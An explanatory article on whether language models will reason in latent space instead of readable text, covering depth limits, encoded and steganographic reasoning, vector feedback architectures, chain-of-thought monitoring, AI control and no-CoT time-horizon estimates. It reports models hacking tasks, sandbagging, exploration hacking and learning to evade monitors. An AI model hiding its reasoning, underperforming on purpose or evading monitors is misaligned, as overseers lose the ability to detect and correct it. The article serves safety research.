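# Cheap experiments on whether future AI models will reason in latent space

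## What does it mean for a model to reason in latent space?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that continue text. Since late 2024, developers have trained the leading models to write out their reasoning, in a form people can read, before they answer a hard question. In latent reasoning, a model instead works through the problem in its internal numbers (its "latent space") and writes only the result. Safety researchers rely on written reasoning because it sometimes shows a model planning to cheat or deceive, and they would lose this evidence if later models no longer needed to write it. Future models can't be tested yet, but quite a few cheap experiments on existing models bear on whether future ones will reason in latent space. Judging those experiments requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a question to a word.

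### Inside one forward pass

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a second component processes the information at each position separately (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The vectors computed along the way are called activations. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it outputs one of them. One run through this process is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass to produce the next one.

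A model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, has 94 layers, according to Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda's *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). It uses the same 94 to produce the word "the" as to produce the last digit of a long multiplication. Models get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, or trace, which is text they write for themselves before they answer or act.

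### Why long reasoning goes through text

A made-up calculation with ten steps starts with the number 6. Step one squares the number, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. Step two squares the result, adds 2 and keeps the last two digits, and so on up to step ten. The results are 37, 71, 44, 40, 05, 31, 68, 32, 33 and 99, and each depends on the one before.

Suppose a toy model has three layers, each able to do one step of this ten-step problem. (Real layers do not line up with steps so neatly.) If the model must answer at once, its single pass gets as far as 44 and it has to guess the rest. If it can write down intermediate results, it can finish all ten steps in four passes. The first pass prints 44. The second takes 44 in at the first layer, works through 40 and 05, and prints 31. The third prints 33, and the fourth does the last step and prints 99.

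The model can't keep the 44 in its activations and carry on from there at the next token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer can look back at earlier positions, but only at what the layer below it produced there. Information therefore moves forward along the text and up through the layers, but never down. The 44 is at the top, where no layer remains to work on it, and the model can only bring it back to the bottom by printing a token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-layer transformer much like this one, and notes that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper.

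*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only what a shallow circuit can, meaning one whose number of levels stays the same however long the input grows. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. Some long calculations don't need to be done one step at a time. Many of the additions in a sum of a hundred numbers can be done in parallel, for example, and the paper counts modular addition among the problems that a transformer can solve this way. Nobody knows a parallel shortcut for repeated squaring or the composition of permutations, though the claim that none exists rests on widely believed but unproven conjectures. The toy calculation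 uses squaring for this reason, although a version with only a hundred possible values is small enough for a model to solve by memorisation.

He and colleagues studied what happens when a trained model loses its chain of thought. They proved that replacing the chain with something that ignores its content reduces accuracy to what a shallow circuit could achieve on the same task. They then trained small transformers to track a long series of rearrangements of five objects. The models solved every length from 8 to 128 with a chain, but fell to chance when it was erased. Models without a chain succeeded only on short series, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. Erasing the chains of open-weight reasoning models lowered their accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

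The mathematics results are weaker evidence than the rest, because nobody knows how many of those problems a shallow computation could solve, and a model that has always had its chain of thought may do badly without it for reasons other than depth. The theorem describes what happens as problems grow, so it cannot show whether a model with 94 layers needs text to answer a particular question. Finding out requires running the test, or at least bounding the depth of the actual network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) bounds a network's "opaque serial depth", which is the length of the longest computation it can do between one readable token and the next.

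None of this requires the notes to make sense to a person, as He and colleagues point out. The toy model needs a token that makes its next pass continue from 44, and any token would work if both passes used it the same way. The reason to expect a plain "44" is that models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and a token is most useful for that when the model uses it with the same meaning as the people who wrote the text. Later, reasoning training rewards the model for correct answers, more or less regardless of how the working reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that this later training has so far shaped the chain less than the early training did, but that scaling it up greatly might change that.

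### Four ways out of readable text

**A model could take more steps within one forward pass.** With ten layers, the toy model prints 99 straight away, without writing any intermediate steps. Something like this already happens on a small scale. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced the activations and found a pattern representing Texas on the way from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model took the middle step without writing it, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the answer.

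Models can fail at even two steps of reasoning in latent space. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught models, including GPT-4o, invented facts and then asked questions that required two facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one of the two was a natural fact. A developer can get more steps per pass without adding layers by running some of the layers several times before each token. This technique is called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it.

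A model can spread its computation over tokens unrelated to the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3, another open-weight model, questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. It got 54% right when it answered immediately, and about 72% when a hundred or more dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet came between the question and the answer. The dots contain no information about Mozart, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute.

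*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) distinguishes two things that a written chain gives a model. The tokens carry results from step to step, and their positions offer room for parallel work. Dots offer that room but don't carry results, so they would not help the toy model, which still has only three layers at each position. Brauer and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in DeepSeek V3. When it solved small systems of equations with dots, its activations looked more like its usual single pass stretched over more positions than like a written derivation. Some of the gain from dots may also have other causes, since extra tokens shift positions and attention. For this reason, Baherwani and colleagues don't attribute the gains in their own filler experiments to extra computation alone.

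**A model can encode its reasoning in the text.** Suppose the toy model prints "violet" where it used to print 44, and its next pass treats "violet" as 44. The work still goes through written tokens, as the depth argument requires, but the reader learns nothing from them. The Decoder, a technology news site, described something milder in real traces from OpenAI reasoning models. In those traces, "watchers" often stood for human overseers, while "illusions" appeared in cryptic phrases with a shifting meaning. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research discusses how this vocabulary grows during capabilities training without its words settling into fixed meanings.

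That makes a trace harder to read, but it does not establish encoded reasoning, which would require the model to calculate with the odd words. A more demanding variant is steganographic reasoning, where the model does the computation in text that looks like an innocent answer to some other task. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes this from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides a fact it already has in harmless prose and does not use the hidden encoding to compute anything.

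**Some architectures feed vectors back into the model in place of words.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a 2024 design called Coconut, in which the model's final vector from each pass goes back in at the bottom as the next input, instead of being used to choose a token. The toy model could then take its 44 back in as numbers and run through all ten steps, or ten thousand, without printing anything. People call this "neuralese". Part of the attraction is that a vector can hold far more than a single token can. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lists several related designs. One of them, abstract chain of thought, is close to encoded reasoning because the model still produces tokens, but from an enlarged vocabulary whose new tokens never had a human meaning.

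Encoded reasoning passes through the text, so strictly speaking it is not latent. It belongs in the same discussion because readers are just as unable to follow it.

Results about any one of these are weak evidence about the others. If a model gets from Dallas to Austin without writing out the step between them, then two steps fit into its layers. This doesn't show that it can use a private code, which requires the pass that writes a token and the pass that reads it to share a convention they didn't learn from human text. Gains from dots show that a model can use extra width, but the dots don't add depth. No test of an ordinary transformer can show whether a company will ship a model that feeds vectors back into itself, because the company will decide that based on cost and performance.

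### The case for reading the trace

Latent reasoning matters to two lines of safety research, trace monitoring and interpretability. Trace monitoring means having a person or another model read the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. A monitor that finds something suspicious can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case for closer review. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists trace monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. Interpretability tries to read or explain the activations and mechanisms inside the network, as in the Dallas experiment. It does not depend on the model writing anything, but it is difficult. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only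 a small part of the mechanism.

The standard case for trace monitoring is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper with about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Its argument starts from the fact that developers reward a reasoning model's final result and mostly do not grade its trace. The trace may therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as a plan to misbehave.

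Korbak and colleagues add the depth argument. The gravest harms they have in mind, such as a model sabotaging a project or copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably require a lot of planning. Planning involves storing intermediate results, and for a long enough chain of steps, a transformer can store them only in its written text. People can read that text by default because models learned to write from people. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the "externalized reasoning property", and they claim it only for current systems and sufficiently difficult tasks.

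They also distinguish between needing to write reasoning down and merely tending to. The three-layer toy model needs to write 44, but a model that could name Austin without writing anything down may still write "Texas" first out of habit. Both help a monitor, but training or instructions could remove a habit without hurting performance, whereas a model that needs to write its reasoning down would lose the ability if it stopped. A clean trace on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the model might have done the objectionable part in its activations. Even on a hard task, the need to write guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part might be short enough to leave out.

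Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile, and gave several reasons:

- More reinforcement learning on outcomes could pull traces away from legible English, because nothing in the reward favours legibility.
- Developers might train the trace directly, to make it shorter or more presentable, and so weaken its connection with how the model reaches its decisions.
- Pressure can arrive indirectly. The same weights produce the answer and the trace, so training the answer to look good may teach the trace to look good too.
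- New architectures could let models reason in vectors and dispense with words.

They also worried that models would come to do more within their activations, so that fewer dangerous tasks would require text, and that a model aware of a monitor might deliberately obscure its reasoning. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made much of the same argument. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written text for serial reasoning until interpretability offers a similar level of insight. The Forum judged that interpretability did not yet do so.

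In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues point out the weakest part of the case. Monitors had already caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, but the researchers could not say in how many of those cases the model needed to write out its reasoning rather than just happening to. They asked for tests of how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and for attempts to make models hide their reasoning from a monitor.

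## When would a result change how research effort is divided?

The tests that Korbak and colleagues asked for are cheap by the standards of AI research, but even a cheap test is a waste if everyone would carry on with the same work whatever the result. Decision theorists measure how useful a test is for a decision by its value of information, which is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best choice now. This value is zero if no possible result would change the choice, though the experiment may still be interesting for other reasons.

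### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a research group has to choose whether to put most of its people on trace monitoring or on interpretability for the next few years. The group thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the crucial reasoning of future models becomes hidden, by whatever route, and a 0.6 chance that it stays readable. All the numbers here are invented, and the payoffs are in arbitrary units of usefulness.

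| Plan | Payoff if reasoning stays readable | Payoff if reasoning becomes hidden | Expected payoff now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-heavy | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Interpretability-heavy | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |

Without further evidence, the group should choose the trace-heavy plan. If p is the chance of hidden reasoning, that plan has an expected value of 10 − 8p and the other has an expected value of 5 + p. These are equal when p is 5/9, or about 0.56, so the group should switch only if its estimate of p rises above that.

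Suppose the group can run a test on an existing model before choosing. The test comes out positive 80% of the time if future reasoning will become hidden, and 20% of the time if it will stay readable. A positive result therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, it raises the chance of hidden reasoning to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and the group should switch to interpretability, with an expected payoff of 5.73. A negative result lowers the chance to about 0.14, and the group should stay with traces, with an expected payoff of 8.86. The expected payoff with the test is 0.44 × 5.73 + 0.56 × 8.86 = 7.48, compared with 6.8 without it, so the test is worth about 0.68. A perfect test would be worth 1.6, which is the most that any experiment on this question could be worth to this group.

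A second test comes out positive 55% of the time in the hidden case and 45% of the time in the readable case. The estimated probability of the hidden case is 0.45 after a positive result and 0.35 after a negative one. Both are below the 5/9 threshold, so the group would do the same thing after either result, and the test has no value for this decision.

Whether a positive result should change how effort is divided depends on how many times more often it turns up in the hidden case than in the readable one. Starting from 0.4, the group needs a ratio of at least 15/8, or just under 2. The first test has a ratio of 4 and the second about 1.2. Four positive results in a row from tests as weak as the second would be enough only if the tests were independent, which four versions of one puzzle on the same small model are not.

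A test's value also depends on the group's starting estimate. At 0.52, the weaker test has a value of only about 0.06, because a positive result raises the estimate just past the switching point. At 0.9, even the stronger test has no value, because a negative result would lower the estimate only to 0.69, and the group should work on interpretability either way.

### Splitting the effort gradually

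Real groups can divide their people between the two lines of work in any proportion. If the tenth person on a line adds as much as the first, the best plan is still to put everyone on whichever line looks better. With diminishing returns, it can be better to split the group. Suppose that quadrupling the effort on either line only doubles the result, and that the table gives what each line yields with the whole group on it. At a 0.4 chance of hidden reasoning, the best split then puts about 61% of the group on traces. A positive result from the stronger test lowers that share to 35%, and a negative one raises it to 75%. The weaker test moves it to 58% or 64%.

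Even the weaker test now changes how effort is divided, but its value is less than 0.01. The value of the stronger test falls from 0.68 to 0.17, because a group that already works on both lines has less to gain from a correction. In practice people also need time to retrain, so a shift of three percentage points would probably not be worth it.

"Readable" in this example also covers several things that could go wrong separately. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for trace monitoring to work:

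- The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to do so for complex problems.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text matches the computation.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
- The trace adds something to what the monitor could learn from the model's actions alone.

If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding (another invented number), all five would hold only 59% of the time. If a perfect test showed that one condition failed, the group should switch at once. If it showed that the condition held, the chance that at least one of the five fails would drop only from 41% to 34%, and the group would carry on as before. Reassuring results from narrow tests should therefore influence people less than alarming ones of the same quality.

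Testing the looped layers reported in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would leave some concerns about the model unresolved. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks trace monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, most of the risk would remain even if a test found no problem with the architecture. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets, and no measurement of Astra can show how far other companies will follow it.

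### Why cheap tests are often weak evidence

A cheap test usually goes wrong by making the two percentages in the example more alike.

Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to get a model to show what it can do, can make a test result uninformative. Schulz describes errors in both directions for tests without a chain of thought. A researcher may overestimate the model by closing off its thinking section but leaving it free to reason in its answer, or underestimate it, for instance because the model is sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). If the elicitation is bad enough, even a model that can reason silently will fail, so failure doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore calls for "well-elicited" measurements, for example after substantial fine-tuning on tasks of the same kind. Even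 fine-tuning may not reveal what a model can do, since the model could avoid trying the actions that training would reinforce. Schulz calls this exploration hacking and notes that nobody has yet validated the proposed remedies.

Toy tasks are useful because researchers know how many steps a solution takes. But a model that can do arithmetic without writing out its reasoning may still be unable to plan sabotage that way, and sabotage matters more for safety. To address this, Schulz proposes running the existing tests of dangerous capabilities with the chain of thought removed. Redwood Research likewise wants tests without written reasoning to focus on the most worrying abilities, such as subverting oversight.

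Small models raise a similar problem. Redwood Research wants companies to report on all their "near-frontier" models, including prototypes that the public never sees. It defines these as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. It wants this partly because abandoning an architecture is cheaper early in its development. Outsiders mostly have to work with older or smaller models, and they may not know which latent reasoning models to study. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind finds it "highly unclear" which of today's latent reasoning models resemble the eventual ones, though it thinks studying any of them will probably teach researchers something.

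Developers can test the relevant models, but Davies and Bearman point out that developers' disclosures rest mostly on private evaluations and configurations, which outsiders struggle to replicate. Readers often have to choose between an experiment that anyone can repeat on a model that may not be relevant and a company's figure for one that is.

The easiest flaw to miss is that researchers should expect the same result whether or not models are shifting towards latent reasoning. More capable models tend to solve more problems of every kind, including without writing anything, so an increase in problems solved this way is weak evidence of a shift. To correct for this, Redwood Research suggests that a company estimate how much a change in architecture or training raises the model's score without written reasoning, and how much it raises the score overall, using a single index that combines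 many benchmarks. The company would then compare the two gains with the historical trend. An unusually large gain without written reasoning would suggest that the change favours latent reasoning in particular.

Some measures of monitorability have this fault too. Schulz objects that they cannot detect steganography, so a model that encoded its reasoning could still score well. A bad score is also ambiguous, because a model might do badly by inventing reasons for its answers but still need to write down any plan for a catastrophe where a monitor could read it. Experiments that train a model directly against a monitor have a related problem. Schulz takes earlier work to show that enough of this training produces evasion, so showing it again adds little. It would be more useful to know how much of this training it takes to produce evasion and whether ordinary training applies comparable pressure,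 a comparison Schulz describes as an open problem.

### Fixing the threshold before the run

The 80% and 20% in the example apply only if "positive" has a fixed meaning. Suppose researchers score the stronger test in three different ways and report a positive result if any of the three scores is positive. If the scores are independent, the researchers will report a positive result 99% of the time in the hidden case and 49% of the time in the readable case. The ratio drops from 4 to about 2, and a positive result raises the estimate to 0.58 instead of 0.73. With five ways of scoring, a positive result no longer justifies switching. A reader who sees only the positive score will still estimate 0.73.

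People can honestly interpret the same result in different ways. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems without writing anything, someone who already expects latent reasoning will think that's a lot, while someone who favors monitoring reasoning traces will find it reassuringly low. Before the run, researchers should write down the model, the tasks, the amount of elicitation and the score that would count as positive. They should also write down how often they would expect that score if future models will reason in latent space and if they won't, and what they would do differently if they got it. If they can't say what they would do differently, they may still have a good reason to run the experiment, but that reason isn't to decide how to divide effort.

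Schulz has done part of this in public by setting up prediction markets on technical milestones, including whether the leading AI systems will still be reasoning models. The markets put a number on people's expectations before the evidence comes in. Redwood Research asks companies for a written policy on which architectures they think could greatly increase latent reasoning, what evidence would show that such an architecture does not reduce monitorability, and how they would trade performance against monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls for standard evaluations, which would at least let companies set their thresholds on the same measure.

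Participants in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, considered a threshold with a consequence, under which a developer would have to stop scaling up once it could no longer monitor and audit its models. The developer could pass by using reasoning traces, interpretability or any other method. If the traces stopped working, it could undo the change that caused the problem or turn to interpretability. The rule would not require predicting which method will last, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as passing. Public criticism may be a poor substitute for such a rule. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting a substantial decline in its monitorability and drawing a good deal of scrutiny for it.

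### Where researchers would put the effort

Few people want to put all research effort into either interpretability or trace monitoring. For example, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' position paper in favour of trace monitoring. People disagree mostly about how much effort each approach should get and how long reasoning traces will stay readable.

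Schulz would base safety arguments on reasoning traces while models still write them. Companies have mostly argued that their models are safe because the models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, but that argument is getting weaker as models improve. A company could instead show that its model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would catch the model planning one there. The trace would not have to be complete or honest, and the model could reason silently about harmless matters, as long as any dangerous reasoning had to be visible to the monitor. Schulz accepts that this approach depends on reasoning models remaining the leading kind, and that safety work would have to change course if another kind replaced them first.

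In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat the survival of readable traces as something companies and governments can influence. A company might move away from human language to save money because it fears its competitors will move first, even if all companies would be better off staying with it. How hard this is to prevent depends on how the cost to developers of keeping their models monitorable, which the report calls the "monitorability tax", compares with the benefit to society. A successful agreement would lower the 0.4 in the worked example, which a test can only help estimate. But an agreement could also make things worse, because companies that held back for years and then gave up could put a great deal of computing power into the new architectures at once. Delaney and colleagues also want outside researchers to develop ways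 of monitoring the next generation of architectures in case readable traces don't survive.

Trace work may also be worth more than the example's 2 if reasoning later becomes hidden. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that each extra period of readable reasoning allows better research on capable systems and better investigation of incidents. After the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, for example, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what OpenAI's agents had done.

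Google DeepMind's interpretability team sees research on reasoning traces and research on model internals as compatible. It thinks interpretability researchers could design better measures of monitorability and find out what breaks it. In work the team supervised, researchers treated the sentences of a chain of thought as steps in a computation, and resampled the text starting before and after a sentence to see how much that sentence changed the chance of a correct answer. The team expects the field to move to vector-based reasoning eventually, and finding a replacement for trace monitoring is a high priority for it. Shah and Farquhar say a key goal of the company's interpretability work is to prepare for models without a monitorable chain of thought.

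The same team has already changed direction because of experimental results. It had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that people may be able to interpret. Shah and Farquhar report that the team tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Those experiments tested the tools for their intended uses, so they were much more directly relevant to the decision than a puzzle about silent arithmetic would be.

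Other researchers give more priority to building tools for internal states now. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from a long-term effort to understand whole networks to work that could help within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Such a result therefore influenced the team's priorities, though Lindsey also cites a need to investigate misbehaviour that had already occurred. OpenAI is also looking into activation monitoring, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

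One could argue for going further and reducing the field's dependence on traces now, because even a completely accurate trace leaves out the work done inside each forward pass. Models are also improving so quickly that it is risky to rely on current ones being bad at deceiving people through their traces. Both points suggest that researchers need better tools for reading activations, but whether they can get them is a separate question ("Could interpretability read reasoning that never becomes text?").

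AI control means getting useful work out of a model that may be misaligned while preventing it from doing serious harm. Some control researchers plan safeguards as if they had no reasoning traces to read, because they think the models most in need of control could well be the ones that reason in vectors. Shah and Farquhar also expect to rely on control next if models' reasoning can no longer be monitored. Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledges that control has a practical advantage over interpretability, because researchers can test safeguards by measuring how well a model subverts them, without needing a theory of what happens inside it.

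Some control researchers design safeguards that don't rely on readable reasoning traces. Most cheap experiments on latent reasoning would have little effect on these researchers' decisions, because they would build the same safeguards after either result. The drawback of this approach grows the longer traces stay readable. If traces stay readable for another ten years, a researcher who never uses them will have spent that time building weaker monitors than necessary.

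## How much can models work out without writing anything down?

The most direct way to measure latent reasoning is to ask a model the same hard questions twice, once allowing it to write a chain of thought and once allowing only the answer. If the model can answer a question only with a chain of thought, a monitor can expect to see some of the reasoning there.

A model told to skip its thinking section may reason in its answer instead, or in the comments of a program it is writing. To prevent this, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, wrote a separate prompt for each set of questions and used settings that restrict the output format. For one set of computer tasks, the prompt forbade comments in code and planning inside print statements. Their main results use only questions with short answers, often a single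 token, because a long answer leaves room to reason.

*Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) uses another method to keep models from writing down their reasoning. A typical prompt, written in English, tells the model to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The language of the model's first word shows which sum it took to be larger, and it can't write anything before that word. Across 18 models and 4,000 such prompts, GPT-4.5 did best, choosing the correct language about 75% of the time.

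The foreign language was always the right choice in the first set, so a model could also have scored well by switching language whenever a prompt mentioned one. Hagendorff and Fabi tested for this shortcut with a smaller set in which English was right, and the models averaged 86.5%. A model that does well on both sets is probably not using the shortcut. But a model that always replies in English would also do well on the second set, and they accept that some models may have relied on shortcuts. They also left out reasoning models, and the percentage of replies in the correct language doesn't measure how much reasoning a model can do silently.

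### From scores to minutes

To measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down, researchers need a measure of how much reasoning each question takes. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses the time a human would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A no-CoT time horizon is the same quantity for a model that isn't allowed to write out any reasoning.

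The calculation starts from a list of questions, the time each one takes a person, and whether the model got it right. Models tend to do worse on questions that take people longer, so researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. One way to write it is

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the human time for a question, h is the horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. Suppose a model has a horizon of 3 minutes. If k is 1, its odds on a 12-minute question are 1 to 4, or 20%. If k is only 0.25, its chance on the same question is 41%. With a curve that flat, success hardly depends on length, and a small change in the scores can move the horizon a long way.

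Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied this method to competition mathematics, using a language model to estimate how long each problem would take a person. He put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon doubled about every nine months.

Ward and colleagues extended Greenblatt's work to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and to 43 sets of questions. The questions cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools, as well as safety topics such as steganography and scheming. They had records of how long people took on some sets, ran small trials for others, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. They put GPT-5.5's horizon at about 3 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019.

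They also measured difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on human times. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempted each question eight times with a chain of thought, and they took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can silently answer half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, or over a thousand words. This "token horizon" doubled every 437 days. However, it depends on how wordy o3-mini is, and it excludes any question that o3-mini never solved.

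The results in minutes are much less certain than they look. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, and the interval for GPT-5.5's 3-minute result is about 50 seconds to just over an hour. When the team used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time hardly changed (349 days), but the interval widened to 166 to 1,883 days. So the estimated times don't seem to have biased the trend much, but the measured times alone are consistent with doubling times from about six months to about five years.

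The main results also include few long tasks. In the online discussion of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reader pointed out that only one kind of task, which involves spotting sabotage by another AI, takes people more than half an hour. The team replied that its full collection has more long tasks, that including them changes the trend only a little, and that leaving out any single set of tasks doesn't change the conclusions. This is a fair defence of the trend, but the extra tasks involve writing programs or acting over many turns, so it is hardest to be sure with these tasks that a model isn't reasoning in its output.

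### Checking the extrapolation

Ward and colleagues extend their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Their data end in April 2026, and doubling GPT-5.5's 3 minutes every 373 days from then gives higher figures. The start of 2028 is about 620 days later, or 1.66 doublings, which gives 9.5 minutes. The start of 2030 is about 1,350 days after April 2026, or 3.62 doublings, which gives 37 minutes.

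Both answers are higher than the published ones, probably because they start from GPT-5.5. A trend forecast starts from the line fitted through all the models, and GPT-5.5 seems to lie above that line. Starting from 2.1 minutes instead of 3 gives 6.6 and 26 minutes, close to the published figures. The same calculation for the token horizon gives about 4,000 tokens in 2028 and 12,800 in 2030. Ward and colleagues give 3,700 and 12,000, so GPT-5.5 must be close to the line on that measure.

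Uncertainty in the doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Ward and colleagues note that even the slowest rate in their interval gives almost 10 minutes by 2030. At the fastest rate, 3 minutes would grow to more than 13 hours.

Horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues compare their result with METR's earlier doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write without limit. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged, because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning. Over two years, a doubling time of 182 days multiplies a horizon by 16, while one of 373 days multiplies it by about 4. The two trends use different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough comparison. Still, this was good news for trace monitoring, because the gap was widening between the hardest tasks models could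 do with written reasoning and the hardest they could do without it.

### A jump with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that, with reasoning switched off, Astra can do a much larger set of tasks than earlier models, including questions where it must immediately answer with a number and can't write out its working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics at 30 minutes, which OpenAI takes to suggest a roughly tenfold increase. In passages quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), AISI warned that the figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training, and said it had little time for testing.

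*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a rerun of 37 of the question sets from Ward and colleagues' study. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, with a median gain of 12 percentage points, but the gains varied greatly.

| Questions answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
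| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra also had a new prompt that told it to answer from immediate recall, which helped suppress its reasoning. Some of its lead may therefore come from better elicitation, though a new prompt seems unlikely to raise a score from 1% to 55%.

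Converting these scores into minutes was much harder, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets and there were too few long questions for it to fail. The fitted curve for the short-answer questions was almost flat, with a k of about 0.28, and put the horizon at 2.5 hours. By the formula above, it also implies that Astra would correctly answer 35% of questions that take a person 25 hours, which is hard to believe.

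To get a more sensible curve, the team added ten imaginary question sets that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would get every question in them wrong. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When the team instead removed the sets Astra had more or less completed, it got about 9 minutes. The team's overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

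The estimate depends heavily on the imaginary sets. With one of them instead of ten, the median estimate is over an hour, and with twenty it is between 13 and 28 minutes, depending on how long the imaginary questions are. A critic in the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* argued that Astra might well solve some questions of two hours or more. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and if it did have one, one could say only that it was probably above 8 minutes.

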